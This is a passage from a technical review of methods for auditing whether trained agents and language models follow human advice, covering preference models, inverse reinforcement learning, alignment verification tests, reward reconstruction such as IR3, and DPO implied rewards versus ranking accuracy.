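In the example, about 35% of the draws leave out the unusual run and give a coefficient of 1, so the interval now reaches 1 instead of stopping at 0.81. The auditor can also drop each run in turn and recompute the coefficient. If removing one run raises it from 0.67 to 1, the auditor should re-examine that run, because it may show the one situation in which the agent's reward departs from the advice. When several people supply the comparisons, or a few agents each produce many runs, the auditor should resample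 the people or the agents for the same reason.

### What a person judges in a clip

The coefficient assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the *partial return* model, because it counts only the rewards inside the clip. They propose that people judge by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

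$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where Σr is the reward collected in the clip, and V\*(s) is the most reward that an agent could still collect from state s onwards. Perfect play has a regret of zero.

Two clips of a car near a brick wall illustrate the difference. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is already heading for the wall but swerves and is only scraped. Suppose driving towards the wall adds 3 points, the scrape subtracts 5, the coming crash would subtract 50, and a car in a safe position can still gain 10.

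| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best possible from the start | Best possible from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 3 | 10 | −50 | 57 |
| Swerves and scrapes the wall | −5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, 3 to −5, while the regret model predicts they will prefer the second, as most people probably would. In an audit, the coefficient would count this pair as a disagreement even if the agent's reward were exactly what the person wants.

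The problem also arises in ordinary tasks. If an agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, all two-step clips that end before the goal have a return of −2, whether the agent is walking towards the goal or away from it. A person would easily tell the two kinds of clip apart, but every pair would tie on reward, so the coefficient would be undefined.

To see which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, then asked them to compare short clips. Across 1,812 choices from 50 people, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but both models left most of the variation unexplained.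 Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, which is more direct evidence that they look beyond the clip.

The participants had learned the game's rewards as amounts of money and were trying to apply them. The experiment therefore shows how people turn a known goal into choices, which may differ from how an adviser judges a robot's posture. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good play, which is less likely when the adviser isn't an expert.

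The two models agree if both runs start in the same state, continue to the end of the task and involve no chance. This is the main argument for showing full runs. An auditor who has to use clips can pair ones that start in the same state and add V\* for each clip's final state to its return. The value estimates that many agents learn during training are a convenient substitute for V\*, but they predict the return this agent would get, which may be well below the best possible.

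When outcomes depend on chance, comparing full runs isn't enough. As in the driving example, two rewards can rank every outcome the same way and still rank gambles over those outcomes differently, so the auditor has to ask people to compare gambles too.

### How to word the question

People can judge a clip by its results or by the quality of its decisions, and the wording of the question might affect which they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with the delivery game, using three groups of only nine people each. One group was asked the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", another was asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the third was asked which path "reflects better decision-making". The question about immediate outcomes shifted answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question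 about decisions produced a smaller shift towards regret, which was not significant.

In a version of the game with random teleporting, the researchers asked another group which path they would "prefer to start with". They meant this to draw attention to both the rewards in the clip and the van's final position. Instead, it significantly shifted answers towards regret, which ignores luck. The wording of a question can affect answers in ways that are hard to predict, so an auditor should test the wording on a few people first and report it with the score.

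Stronger interventions had larger effects. When the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, people's choices moved significantly towards the displayed measure. Each of these groups had about 40 people. Training ten people to calculate one of the two measures also moved their choices towards it, at least in the game they had trained on. In a new game with different rewards, only the training in partial return still had an effect. The training in regret did not, but those participants found it harder to concentrate, and the untrained group was already fairly close to regret.

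These methods were designed to produce better training data, but they can distort an audit. If the auditor shows people the returns under the agent's reward while they choose, they may follow the numbers, and the coefficient will rise without the agent conforming any better. Training can also lead people to give answers they don't believe. Participants in the original game who had learned to choose by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned to choose by regret. A neutral question about full runs is a better starting point because it doesn't suggest what to value.

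People also need a way to say they have no clear preference. The delivery experiments offered both "same" and "can't tell". An auditor should treat "same" as a tie in the person's ranking and leave out "can't tell" answers, because a person who can't judge a pair hasn't said the two runs are equally good.

In the delivery experiments, the researchers also removed many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention (19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment). One rule excluded anyone who preferred a clip that ended in the worst possible outcome over one that didn't. This rule is reasonable when the researchers have taught everyone the same rewards, but in an audit, a similar rule could remove the disagreement the auditor is looking for.

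It is safer to repeat a few pairs later in the session, with the sides swapped, to check whether the person gives the same answers. Someone who mistakenly picks the option they like less on a random 10% of pairs will repeat their answer 82% of the time. A reward that matched their real preferences perfectly would agree with 90% of their answers, giving a coefficient of 0.8. So a coefficient of 0.8 for this person may not indicate any real disagreement with the agent.

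The person should also know how their answers will be used. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers when they believe their answers will train a system. They sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. An adviser who thinks the audit will be used for retraining may exaggerate how much they dislike stooping.

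### Predicting which agents a judge will prefer

If the coefficient is useful, people should usually prefer agents trained on rewards with higher scores. Ma and colleagues tested a version of this in Gran Turismo, using a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, in place of people. A language model wrote reward functions for an agent that should win races and show good sportsmanship, and the researchers trained an agent on each of the more promising ones. The vision-language model then chose the better agent in each pair, producing 400 preferences.

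The researchers calculated each reward function's coefficient from random subsets of these preferences. For every pair of agents, they predicted that the judge would prefer the one whose reward function had the higher coefficient. In this test, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than guessing. The system itself added ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the last selection of reward functions could use only 30. Ma and colleagues accept that selecting by the coefficient probably didn't help much in their main experiment.

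The figure of 100 may be too low, because the subsets came from the same 400 preferences that the researchers were trying to predict. A subset of 100 already contained a quarter of the answers. But other features of the test made it harder. The researchers had cut the training short, so an agent could do badly despite having a good reward, and the reward functions were built from very similar components, which makes it harder to pick the better one. An auditor who wants to detect a complete reversal of the advice may need fewer comparisons.

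No people took part in that test, so it doesn't show whether the coefficient predicts human preferences. Ma and colleagues checked how well the vision-language model could stand in for people by asking ten people who knew the game to judge some of the same pairs. The people agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74.1% of the time when it was given frame-by-frame data from the game as well as video. With video alone, which is all the people had, its agreement fell to 63.0%.

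Without ties, 78.5% agreement corresponds to a coefficient of 0.57, so a reward that scores 0.57 against one player's choices agrees with that player about as well as another player would. The model's 74.1% agreement corresponds to 0.48, so the model is a fairly good substitute for a typical player judging sportsmanship, but an adviser may want something a typical player would not. Before using a model to extend an adviser's comparisons, an auditor should have the model and the adviser judge the same few dozen pairs, including some where the advice conflicts with the task.

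## Recovering preferences from behaviour when the reward cannot be read

Computing the trajectory alignment coefficient requires the agent's reward function, which an outside auditor often can't get. A company may keep the reward private, or may have discarded the learned advice weights when training ended. Even an auditor who has the reward may doubt that the policy learned the behaviour it rewards. In these cases, the auditor has to infer the agent's preferences from its behaviour.

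*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 both to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a reward for training new agents. Any reward that produces good behaviour is enough for training, but an auditor wants to know which outcomes the agent prefers to others. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) states the problem in terms of preferences.

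An auditor with access to the agent's network could also search its activations for human preferences, but finding them doesn't show that the agent follows them. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) trained an agent to collect apples near a simulated human, who grew angry and took apples back if the agent collected too many. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.93 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at predicting from the agent's activations whether the human was content. The agent needed this information to time an electric fence that scared the human away.

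### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose a robot can walk upright, leaning or bent, and always walks bent. Here are four rewards per step that it might be maximising.

| Reward | Upright | Leaning | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walking bent is optimal under all four rewards. A and B differ on whether upright beats leaning, and C is B with 100 added to every option. D is constant, so every policy is optimal under it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward for this reason. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes that several rewards can fit the data equally well even when the data is infinite.

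We can infer more about a robot's preferences when it behaves less consistently. Suppose it walks bent 70% of the time, leaning 20% and upright 10%. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(ηQ), where Q is the option's value and η measures how reliably the agent picks the best one. The value of leaning is then ln(0.2/0.1)/η, or about 0.69/η, higher than that of walking upright. They infer a distribution over rewards and η together, and in their experiments they recovered preferences accurately even from agents that acted suboptimally. This works only if the agent is less likely to make a mistake when the mistake loses more value. If the robot leans because of a loose joint, the 20% isn't evidence of what it prefers.

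*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that when actions have later consequences, behaviour determines the reward only up to an arbitrary value function. This further ambiguity amounts to potential-based shaping, so here too the auditor should compare whole trajectories from the same starting state. The paper also proves that, in one class of control problems, observing a second agent with the same reward but a different discount rate determines the reward up to a constant. An outside auditor will rarely have such an agent, though the developer could train one.

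*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that finding a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. A, B and C all rank bent above upright, so an auditor with good reason to exclude a constant reward can report that ranking without choosing between them, but can't report how upright compares with leaning.

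Many algorithms return a single reward anyway, so they need a rule for choosing one. Ng and Russell proposed the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead picks the reward with the largest gap between the observed behaviour and a baseline policy known to be much worse. Such rules exclude D, but they can add preferences that nobody observed. With rewards limited to between 0 and 2, the widest-margin rule assigns 2 to bent and 0 to the other two. The auditor would then conclude that the robot is indifferent between upright and leaning, although it never chose between them.

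### A short test of alignment

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask a narrower question, whether the agent behaves well enough by the person's standards. Write H for the person's complete reward function. A policy π is ε-value aligned if

$$V^*_H(s) - V^{\pi}_H(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

where the first term is the best return that any agent could get from state s under H, and the second is the return that this policy gets. Exact alignment means ε = 0. H has to include everything the person cares about, so a bare preference for an upright robot is not enough. The person also has to decide how much speed they would give up for it.

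Brown and colleagues compare their method, which uses a few questions that work for any agent, to a driving test. They assume that the person and the robot both value a weighted sum of the same features. Suppose the features are speed and uprightness, and the person gives them weights of 1 and 2.

| Option | Speed | Uprightness | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk upright | 2 | 1 | 4 |
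| Run bent | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stand still, upright | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lie still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's weights, a for speed and b for uprightness, are unknown. The test checks whether the person's best option is also strictly the best for the robot:

- Walking upright beats running bent if 2a + b > 3a, so b must be greater than a.
- Walking upright beats standing still if 2a + b > b, so a must be positive.
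- Walking upright beats lying still if 2a + b > 0. This follows from the other two conditions, so the test can leave it out.

So two questions are enough. The full method does the same for every state, using the expected discounted feature totals after a good action and after a bad one. It uses linear programming to remove redundant questions. A robot with a constant reward (a = b = 0) fails because the inequalities are strict.

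If the robot maximises a reward built from these features, passing the test proves exact alignment in that environment, but the theorem does not prove that every robot that fails is misaligned. The robot can answer with its weights, its rewards in a few states, its value estimates, or its preferences between trajectories. In a small grid where the robot had to reach a goal and avoid water, two pairs of trajectories were enough to verify any robot.

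With most trained policies, though, we can only observe actions, and Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. A robot that errs on 1% of its moves, for example, has a 37% chance of making no mistakes across 100 test states. Of the several ways they tried to choose test states, the most accurate was adapted from an algorithm for teaching by example and was nearly perfect in random grid worlds. Another used the states from which the inequalities were derived. It needed fewer test states but wrongly passed more robots.

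Most people can't write down H, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from pairwise choices in a driving simulator. They estimated the weights from the choices, dropped questions where the estimated difference was smaller than ε, and removed redundant ones. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one used only six of the 100 original questions. Accuracy here means how often the test correctly predicted whether a reward would agree with the true one on more than 1,000 other comparisons, not how well a car would drive.

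A pilot study using real preferences from the researchers themselves scored 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. To decide whether each reward was aligned, the researchers looked at one optimal trajectory and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", since a reward can go wrong in situations that a sensible trajectory never reaches.

### What a test of the best behaviour misses

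A robot with weights of 1 for speed and 100 for uprightness passes the two-question test. It values walking upright at 102, standing still at 100 and running bent at 3. The person would rather see it run bent than stand still, but the test doesn't compare those two. The disagreement doesn't matter on open ground, where the robot can walk upright. At a tunnel too low for that, the robot would stand still outside when the person wants it to run through bent.

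Brown and colleagues deliberately leave out such pairs, because an agent that always takes the best option never acts on its ranking of the others. Tests based on a person's own comparisons are stricter, since people often compare two mediocre trajectories. When the researchers generated random questions and answered them with the estimated weights, almost no reward function passed. They regard this strictness as a flaw, but an auditor checking whether an agent took in advice may want it. The trajectory alignment coefficient also counts pairs of mediocre trajectories.

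In theory, a tester who can build environments can also check how the robot values the lower-ranked options. If the person's rewards are scaled so that the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, leaning might be worth 0.6. In one environment, the robot can stay leaning or accept a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. In a second environment, the chance of the best state is 65%. The robot should stay leaning in the first and gamble in the second. If it does both, leaning is worth between 0.55 and 0.65 to the robot. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can use two such environments, with a suitable gamble for every state, to verify approximate alignment in all environments with the same states and rewards.

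The proof requires a robot that acts optimally in environments it has never seen. A policy trained only to walk has no way to evaluate the gamble, so its choice would be meaningless. A robot with a constant reward could also give all the right answers, since it has no reason to avoid them.

### The Alignment Auditor

Two recent methods apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that a scoring model rates highly. Both compare the trained model with a baseline, the model before this training. They are meant for cases where the reward is hidden, but the researchers tested them with known rewards so they could check the results.

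Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, give both models the same prompt and treat the trained model's text as the preferred one. They turn each text into a list of numbers, φ, taken from the language model's representation of it, and look for weights θ such that the reward θ·φ explains the preferences. They use the Bradley–Terry model to convert differences in reward into preference probabilities. The method produces a distribution over possible weights, so the auditor can see how uncertain they are. If the trained model's texts are always both politer and shorter, for example, a reward for politeness and a reward for brevity fit equally well. Some polite but long texts would help to distinguish them.

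The audit has three stages:

1. Estimate the distribution over rewards from the pairs of texts.
2. Narrow it in five rounds, each using new pairs and starting from the previous round's distribution, and check where the reward remains uncertain.
3. Train the baseline model on the average inferred reward and see whether it comes to behave like the trained model. This stage is optional.

The main experiments used seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Bou and colleagues trained them to continue prompts without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then checked the inferred reward against that classifier.

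The inferred reward identified the trained model's text in 75.2% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and in 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. These figures are hard to interpret because the baselines wrote toxic text only about 12% to 26% of the time even on high-risk prompts, so in many pairs both texts were presumably harmless. The scores for single texts are more informative. A random harmless text received a higher reward than a random toxic one about 83% of the time with the smaller model and 92% with the larger. In a separate test on helpfulness, pairwise accuracy was about 73% for both sizes.

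In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues had earlier inferred a single best-fitting reward for each model. In their simplest test, where a model completed sentences with one adjective, this reward separated toxic from harmless adjectives fairly well (precision 0.75, recall 0.90), but its Kendall's tau with the true reward was only 0.40. If the true reward took two values in equal numbers, even a perfect ranking would have reached only about 0.71. A single estimate also does not show the auditor how many other rewards would have fitted equally well.

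Bou and colleagues measure the width of their distribution by its log-determinant, which fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. The drop is large because it adds up the changes in many weights. If there is one weight for each of the smaller Llama model's 2,048 embedding dimensions, the typical variance fell by about 29%. Pairwise accuracy hardly changed, at 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five.

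So the narrowing shows growing confidence, not necessarily greater accuracy. A distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of these features. And because the calculation treats the weights as independent, it can't properly represent a trade-off like the one between politeness and brevity.

The uncertainty is still useful for finding texts on which the auditor shouldn't trust the inferred reward. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords as markers, the variance of the reward separated marked from unmarked texts with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's score.

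### IR3

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, build one explicit reward function from the contrast between the two models. Their method assumes that training raised or lowered the probability of each answer according to its reward. For an answer y to a prompt x, this gives

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the baseline, and c(x) is an unknown constant for each prompt. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

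| Answer | Baseline | Trained model | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 10% | 40% | 1.39 |
| Neutral | 70% | 50% | −0.34 |
| Curt | 20% | 10% | −0.69 |

The trained model still gives the neutral answer most often, but the polite answer has the highest inferred reward because its probability rose the most. The method therefore reconstructs what the training favoured. Habits the model had before training don't show up as preferences, which matters if the advice concerns one of them. Because the constant is unknown, the auditor can compare the inferred rewards of answers to the same prompt, but not of answers to different prompts.

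Beigi and colleagues need only samples from the two models. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The constant cancels because all five answers share a prompt. When they cut their standard dataset from 50,000 pairs to 5,000, the rank correlation with the true reward fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

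They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, trained with five different known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, averaging about 0.86. The 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the best of the five. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs, and their top tenths overlapped by 89% to 93%. That overlap matters because flaws in a reward do the most damage among the answers it scores highest.

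A reconstructed reward is still a neural network that nobody can read, so Beigi and colleagues break it into features with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a small number of active components. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. In a model trained to give overlong answers, they found 22 suspicious features, which fell into groups such as restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. Scores based on these features detected bad answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three kinds of test.

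To find these features, the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of answers that score highly for the wrong reasons. An auditor who already suspects, for example, that a model ignores advice to be brief could collect them, but without some idea of which advice the model ignores, an auditor would not know what to collect.

### Training a fresh agent on the reward

The constant reward D shows that a reward can fit an agent's behaviour and still be useless for producing that behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) recommend testing a reward directly by freezing it, training a new agent on it from scratch, and seeing how that agent behaves.

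They studied rewards learned from pairwise preferences alongside an agent, using the approach of Christiano and colleagues. In a simulated cheetah task, they used 2,000 comparisons labelled by a program with access to the true reward. They varied how long this original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. With more training, the original agent did better, but fresh agents trained on the finished reward did worse.

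McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better agent produced mostly good runs, so the comparisons contained little about how to get from bad movement to good. The original agent had learned while the reward was changing and no longer needed that guidance. A fresh agent starts out moving badly, where the reward is least reliable. They didn't find the same effect of longer training in a small grid world, so the effect may depend on the task.

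In a larger grid, the learned reward failed in another way. The agent had to stay in one of two rooms, and the original agents rarely visited the other, so the learned reward there was mostly guesswork. Some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. McKinney and colleagues trace this to spuriously high rewards in places the data didn't cover. When they averaged five reward networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original, while the original agents' performance hardly changed. An auditor who had watched only the original agents would not have known which rewards were sound.

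The Alignment Auditor's third stage is a milder version of this check. Bou and colleagues start from the baseline language model, which already writes fluent text. Its first outputs resemble texts they used to infer the reward, so training begins where the reward is most reliable, unlike with the flailing cheetah. Even so, the check found a serious problem with the first-round reward, which trained the model to produce broken fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds gave coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did. The problem would have been hard to detect from pairwise accuracy, which was nearly the same with one round as with five.

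Beigi and colleagues also used the reconstructed reward to retrain from the baseline, with the same settings as the original training. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the retrained model's answers to the original trained model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. It preferred the untrained baseline's answers in 18%. The reconstructed reward closed only about half the gap when measured by a statistical distance between the models' outputs, which fell from 0.046 for the baseline to 0.024 after retraining.

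All three studies had a known reward for scoring the new agent, which an auditor in this position doesn't have. The auditor can instead compare the new agent with the audited one and ask the adviser to judge runs from both. A stricter version of this test would start from a different model or an untrained agent, so that success would depend less on what the baseline could already do.

If the new agent behaves differently, the inferred reward may be wrong, or the training may have failed for some other reason. Repeating the training several times helps, as McKinney and colleagues did with five fresh agents for each cheetah reward. If the new agent behaves the same, the auditor can exclude a constant reward, which would have given it no reason to copy the original. But rewards A and B would both produce a robot that walks bent. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to stop the robot from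 bending and watch what it does instead. If it could always bend during training, its choice between leaning and standing upright may be little more than chance.

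## The same gap in language models and their agents

An auditor has little to compare when a robot always walks bent, but much more with a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, including answers it will almost never write. The auditor can turn those probabilities into a ranking in two ways, and the two rankings can differ.

### The reward that a tuned model implies

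Developers usually train language models on human choices by *preference tuning*. They start from a *reference model* that already writes fluent answers, and collect pairs of answers to the same prompt along with people's choices of the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward r to these choices and train the model to earn as much of it as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. For a single prompt, the goal is

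$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty, as in IR3.

At the best possible π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. Adding probability to y changes the total at a rate of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, so this rate must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula that IR3 uses:

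$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + c$$

Here c is again a constant for each prompt, and the rest is the model's *implied reward*. An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can calculate this reward directly, but one who can only sample text needs a method such as IR3 or the Alignment Auditor.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula into a training method called *direct preference optimization* (DPO). It adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, until the Bradley–Terry formula predicts people's choices from the language model's implied reward.

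Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used the implied reward of DPO-tuned models to rank the models' own new answers, then trained the models further on those rankings. With a correction for length, this raised the models' *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's, by more than 8 percentage points. So the implied reward contained useful information. But without the correction, the answers it ranked highest were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it ranked lowest, although the original preference data had almost no length bias.

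### Two readings of the same model

Suppose tuning changes the probabilities of two answers as follows, with β = 1.

| Answer | Reference model | Tuned model | Ratio | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Rejected by people | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The implied reward ranks the preferred answer first, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose it 71% of the time. Yet the tuned model is still twice as likely to give the rejected answer. (The reference model was five times as likely to.)

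Rearranging the formula again shows how this relates to shaped rewards:

$$\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(y) - \frac{c}{\beta}$$

Apart from the constant, this has the form R + zF. The reference model's log-probability takes the place of the task reward, r is the advice reward, and 1/β is the advice weight. Ranking answers by probability is therefore like ranking them by the shaped reward, while the implied reward isolates the advice. In the table, the advice shifts the scores in the right direction, but too little to change the order.

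The match isn't exact. Nobody chose the reference model's habits as a goal, and developers normally fix β at a positive value before training, so it can't turn negative as the weight did under BiPaRS.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study the share of comparisons in which tuning raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's. They prove that this share approaches its maximum as the DPO loss approaches its minimum over all possible predictors. But they warn that a high share doesn't show which answer the model is more likely to give, or that its answers have improved. Both answers may lose probability. If the preferred answer had fallen from 0.02 to 0.015 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.03, the implied reward would favour the preferred answer by exactly as much as in the table, but 7.5% of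 the model's probability would have moved to other answers, which people may never have compared. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also finds that both probabilities can fall together, and notes that this may make answers unlike the training data more likely.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) produced an extreme case. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to tell correct from incorrect solutions to a graph puzzle, which asks for a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new puzzles, the implied reward ranked the correct solution higher 99.3% of the time, but the model generated no correct solutions. If correct solutions start at a probability of one in a billion, tripling that probability gives them a good implied reward, but the model will still almost never write one.

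Razin and colleagues also found that implied rewards depend heavily on exact wording. Training that raises the reward of one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. In their tests, implied rewards generally did worse than ordinary reward models built from the same six language models when answers were paraphrased or translated, but about as well or better on mathematics and code. An auditor should therefore reword the answers and check that the ranking stays the same before reporting a preference for their content.

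Some human preferences don't fit any implied reward. Suppose people choose answer A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that they will choose A over C about 78% of the time. If they do so only 65% of the time, their ordering is still consistent, but no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model can't remove this kind of error.

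### Why tuned models ranked answers badly

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. The researchers chose this over the implied reward, which uses the ratios of the model's probabilities to those of a reference model, because users receive answers drawn from the model's probabilities. Several well-known tuned models scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

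They also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would have reached. If a share α of raters prefers the first answer, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds in its favour by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the earlier example, the preferred answer was one-fifth as likely as the other under the reference model. If 60% of raters prefer it and β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, so the preferred answer becomes 11.5 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is only 2.25, so even perfect training leaves the preferred answer less likely than the other.

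These are the results on one dataset. The ideal depends on β, so the table gives its median over a range of values.

| Model | Accuracy, per-token probability | Ideal | Accuracy, total probability | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 points. Length partly explains why the scores for total probability are worse than chance. People often prefer longer answers, but each extra word lowers an answer's total probability. Averaging over tokens (words or parts of words) removes this effect, though nobody knows how to make a model sample its answers from such averages. The ideal may also be too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote by a few raters as near certainty.

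The models may never have trained on these datasets, so Chen and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They tested one with 2.8 billion parameters on pairs from its own training data. When it did best on held-out data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

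This happens because DPO measures progress from the reference model. Let m be the preferred answer's lead in implied reward. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice. The lead starts at 0, with a loss of 0.69. To reverse a wrong ranking, m has to exceed

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})}$$

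With odds of 5 to 1 and β = 0.1, a lead of 0.16 is enough, and the loss only has to fall to 0.62. But the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio can easily be 50 instead of 1.6. The lead then has to reach 5, and the loss has to fall to 0.007. DPO pushes on a pair in proportion to 1 − σ(m), so the push drops to about 1% of its starting strength before the ranking is corrected. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn had much longer answers.

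### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues don't recommend using ranking accuracy to measure a model's quality. A model could become excellent at classifying other people's answers and still write badly.

While training the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge its answers to 500 prompts at various points. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability that the model acquired before tuning.

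Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, require an evaluation to give higher scores to answers people prefer and to weight each answer by how often the model writes it. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails the second because it counts a pair fully even if the model would almost never write either answer.

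For a developer, this is a strong argument for win rate, but an auditor needs to know whose preferences the judge applies. If a user asks for brief answers and the judge looks only at general quality, a model can win most comparisons with long answers. The win rate then hides that the model ignored the user's advice, just as a task score does. A judge who also wants brief answers would notice, but the win rate alone wouldn't show whether the model lost because of length or something else.

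### Later results

Researchers have since tried to improve the rankings in opposite ways. Because DPO was found unable to correct wrongly ranked pairs, *FocalPO* (2025) concentrates training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) instead strengthen the training signal on pairs the model ranks wrongly, in a method called *AMaPO*. Like Chen and colleagues, they define ranking accuracy by the model's own probabilities. They tested Llama 3 8B, tuned by their method and others, on pairs where the preferred answer had a better, equal or worse writing style than the rejected one. SimPO in the table is an earlier variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages over tokens.

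| Method | Better style | Equal style | Worse style | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% | 18.2% |
| SimPO | 87.5% | 60.2% | 23.3% | 22.0% |
| AMaPO | 87.8% | 62.6% | 25.4% | 26.4% |

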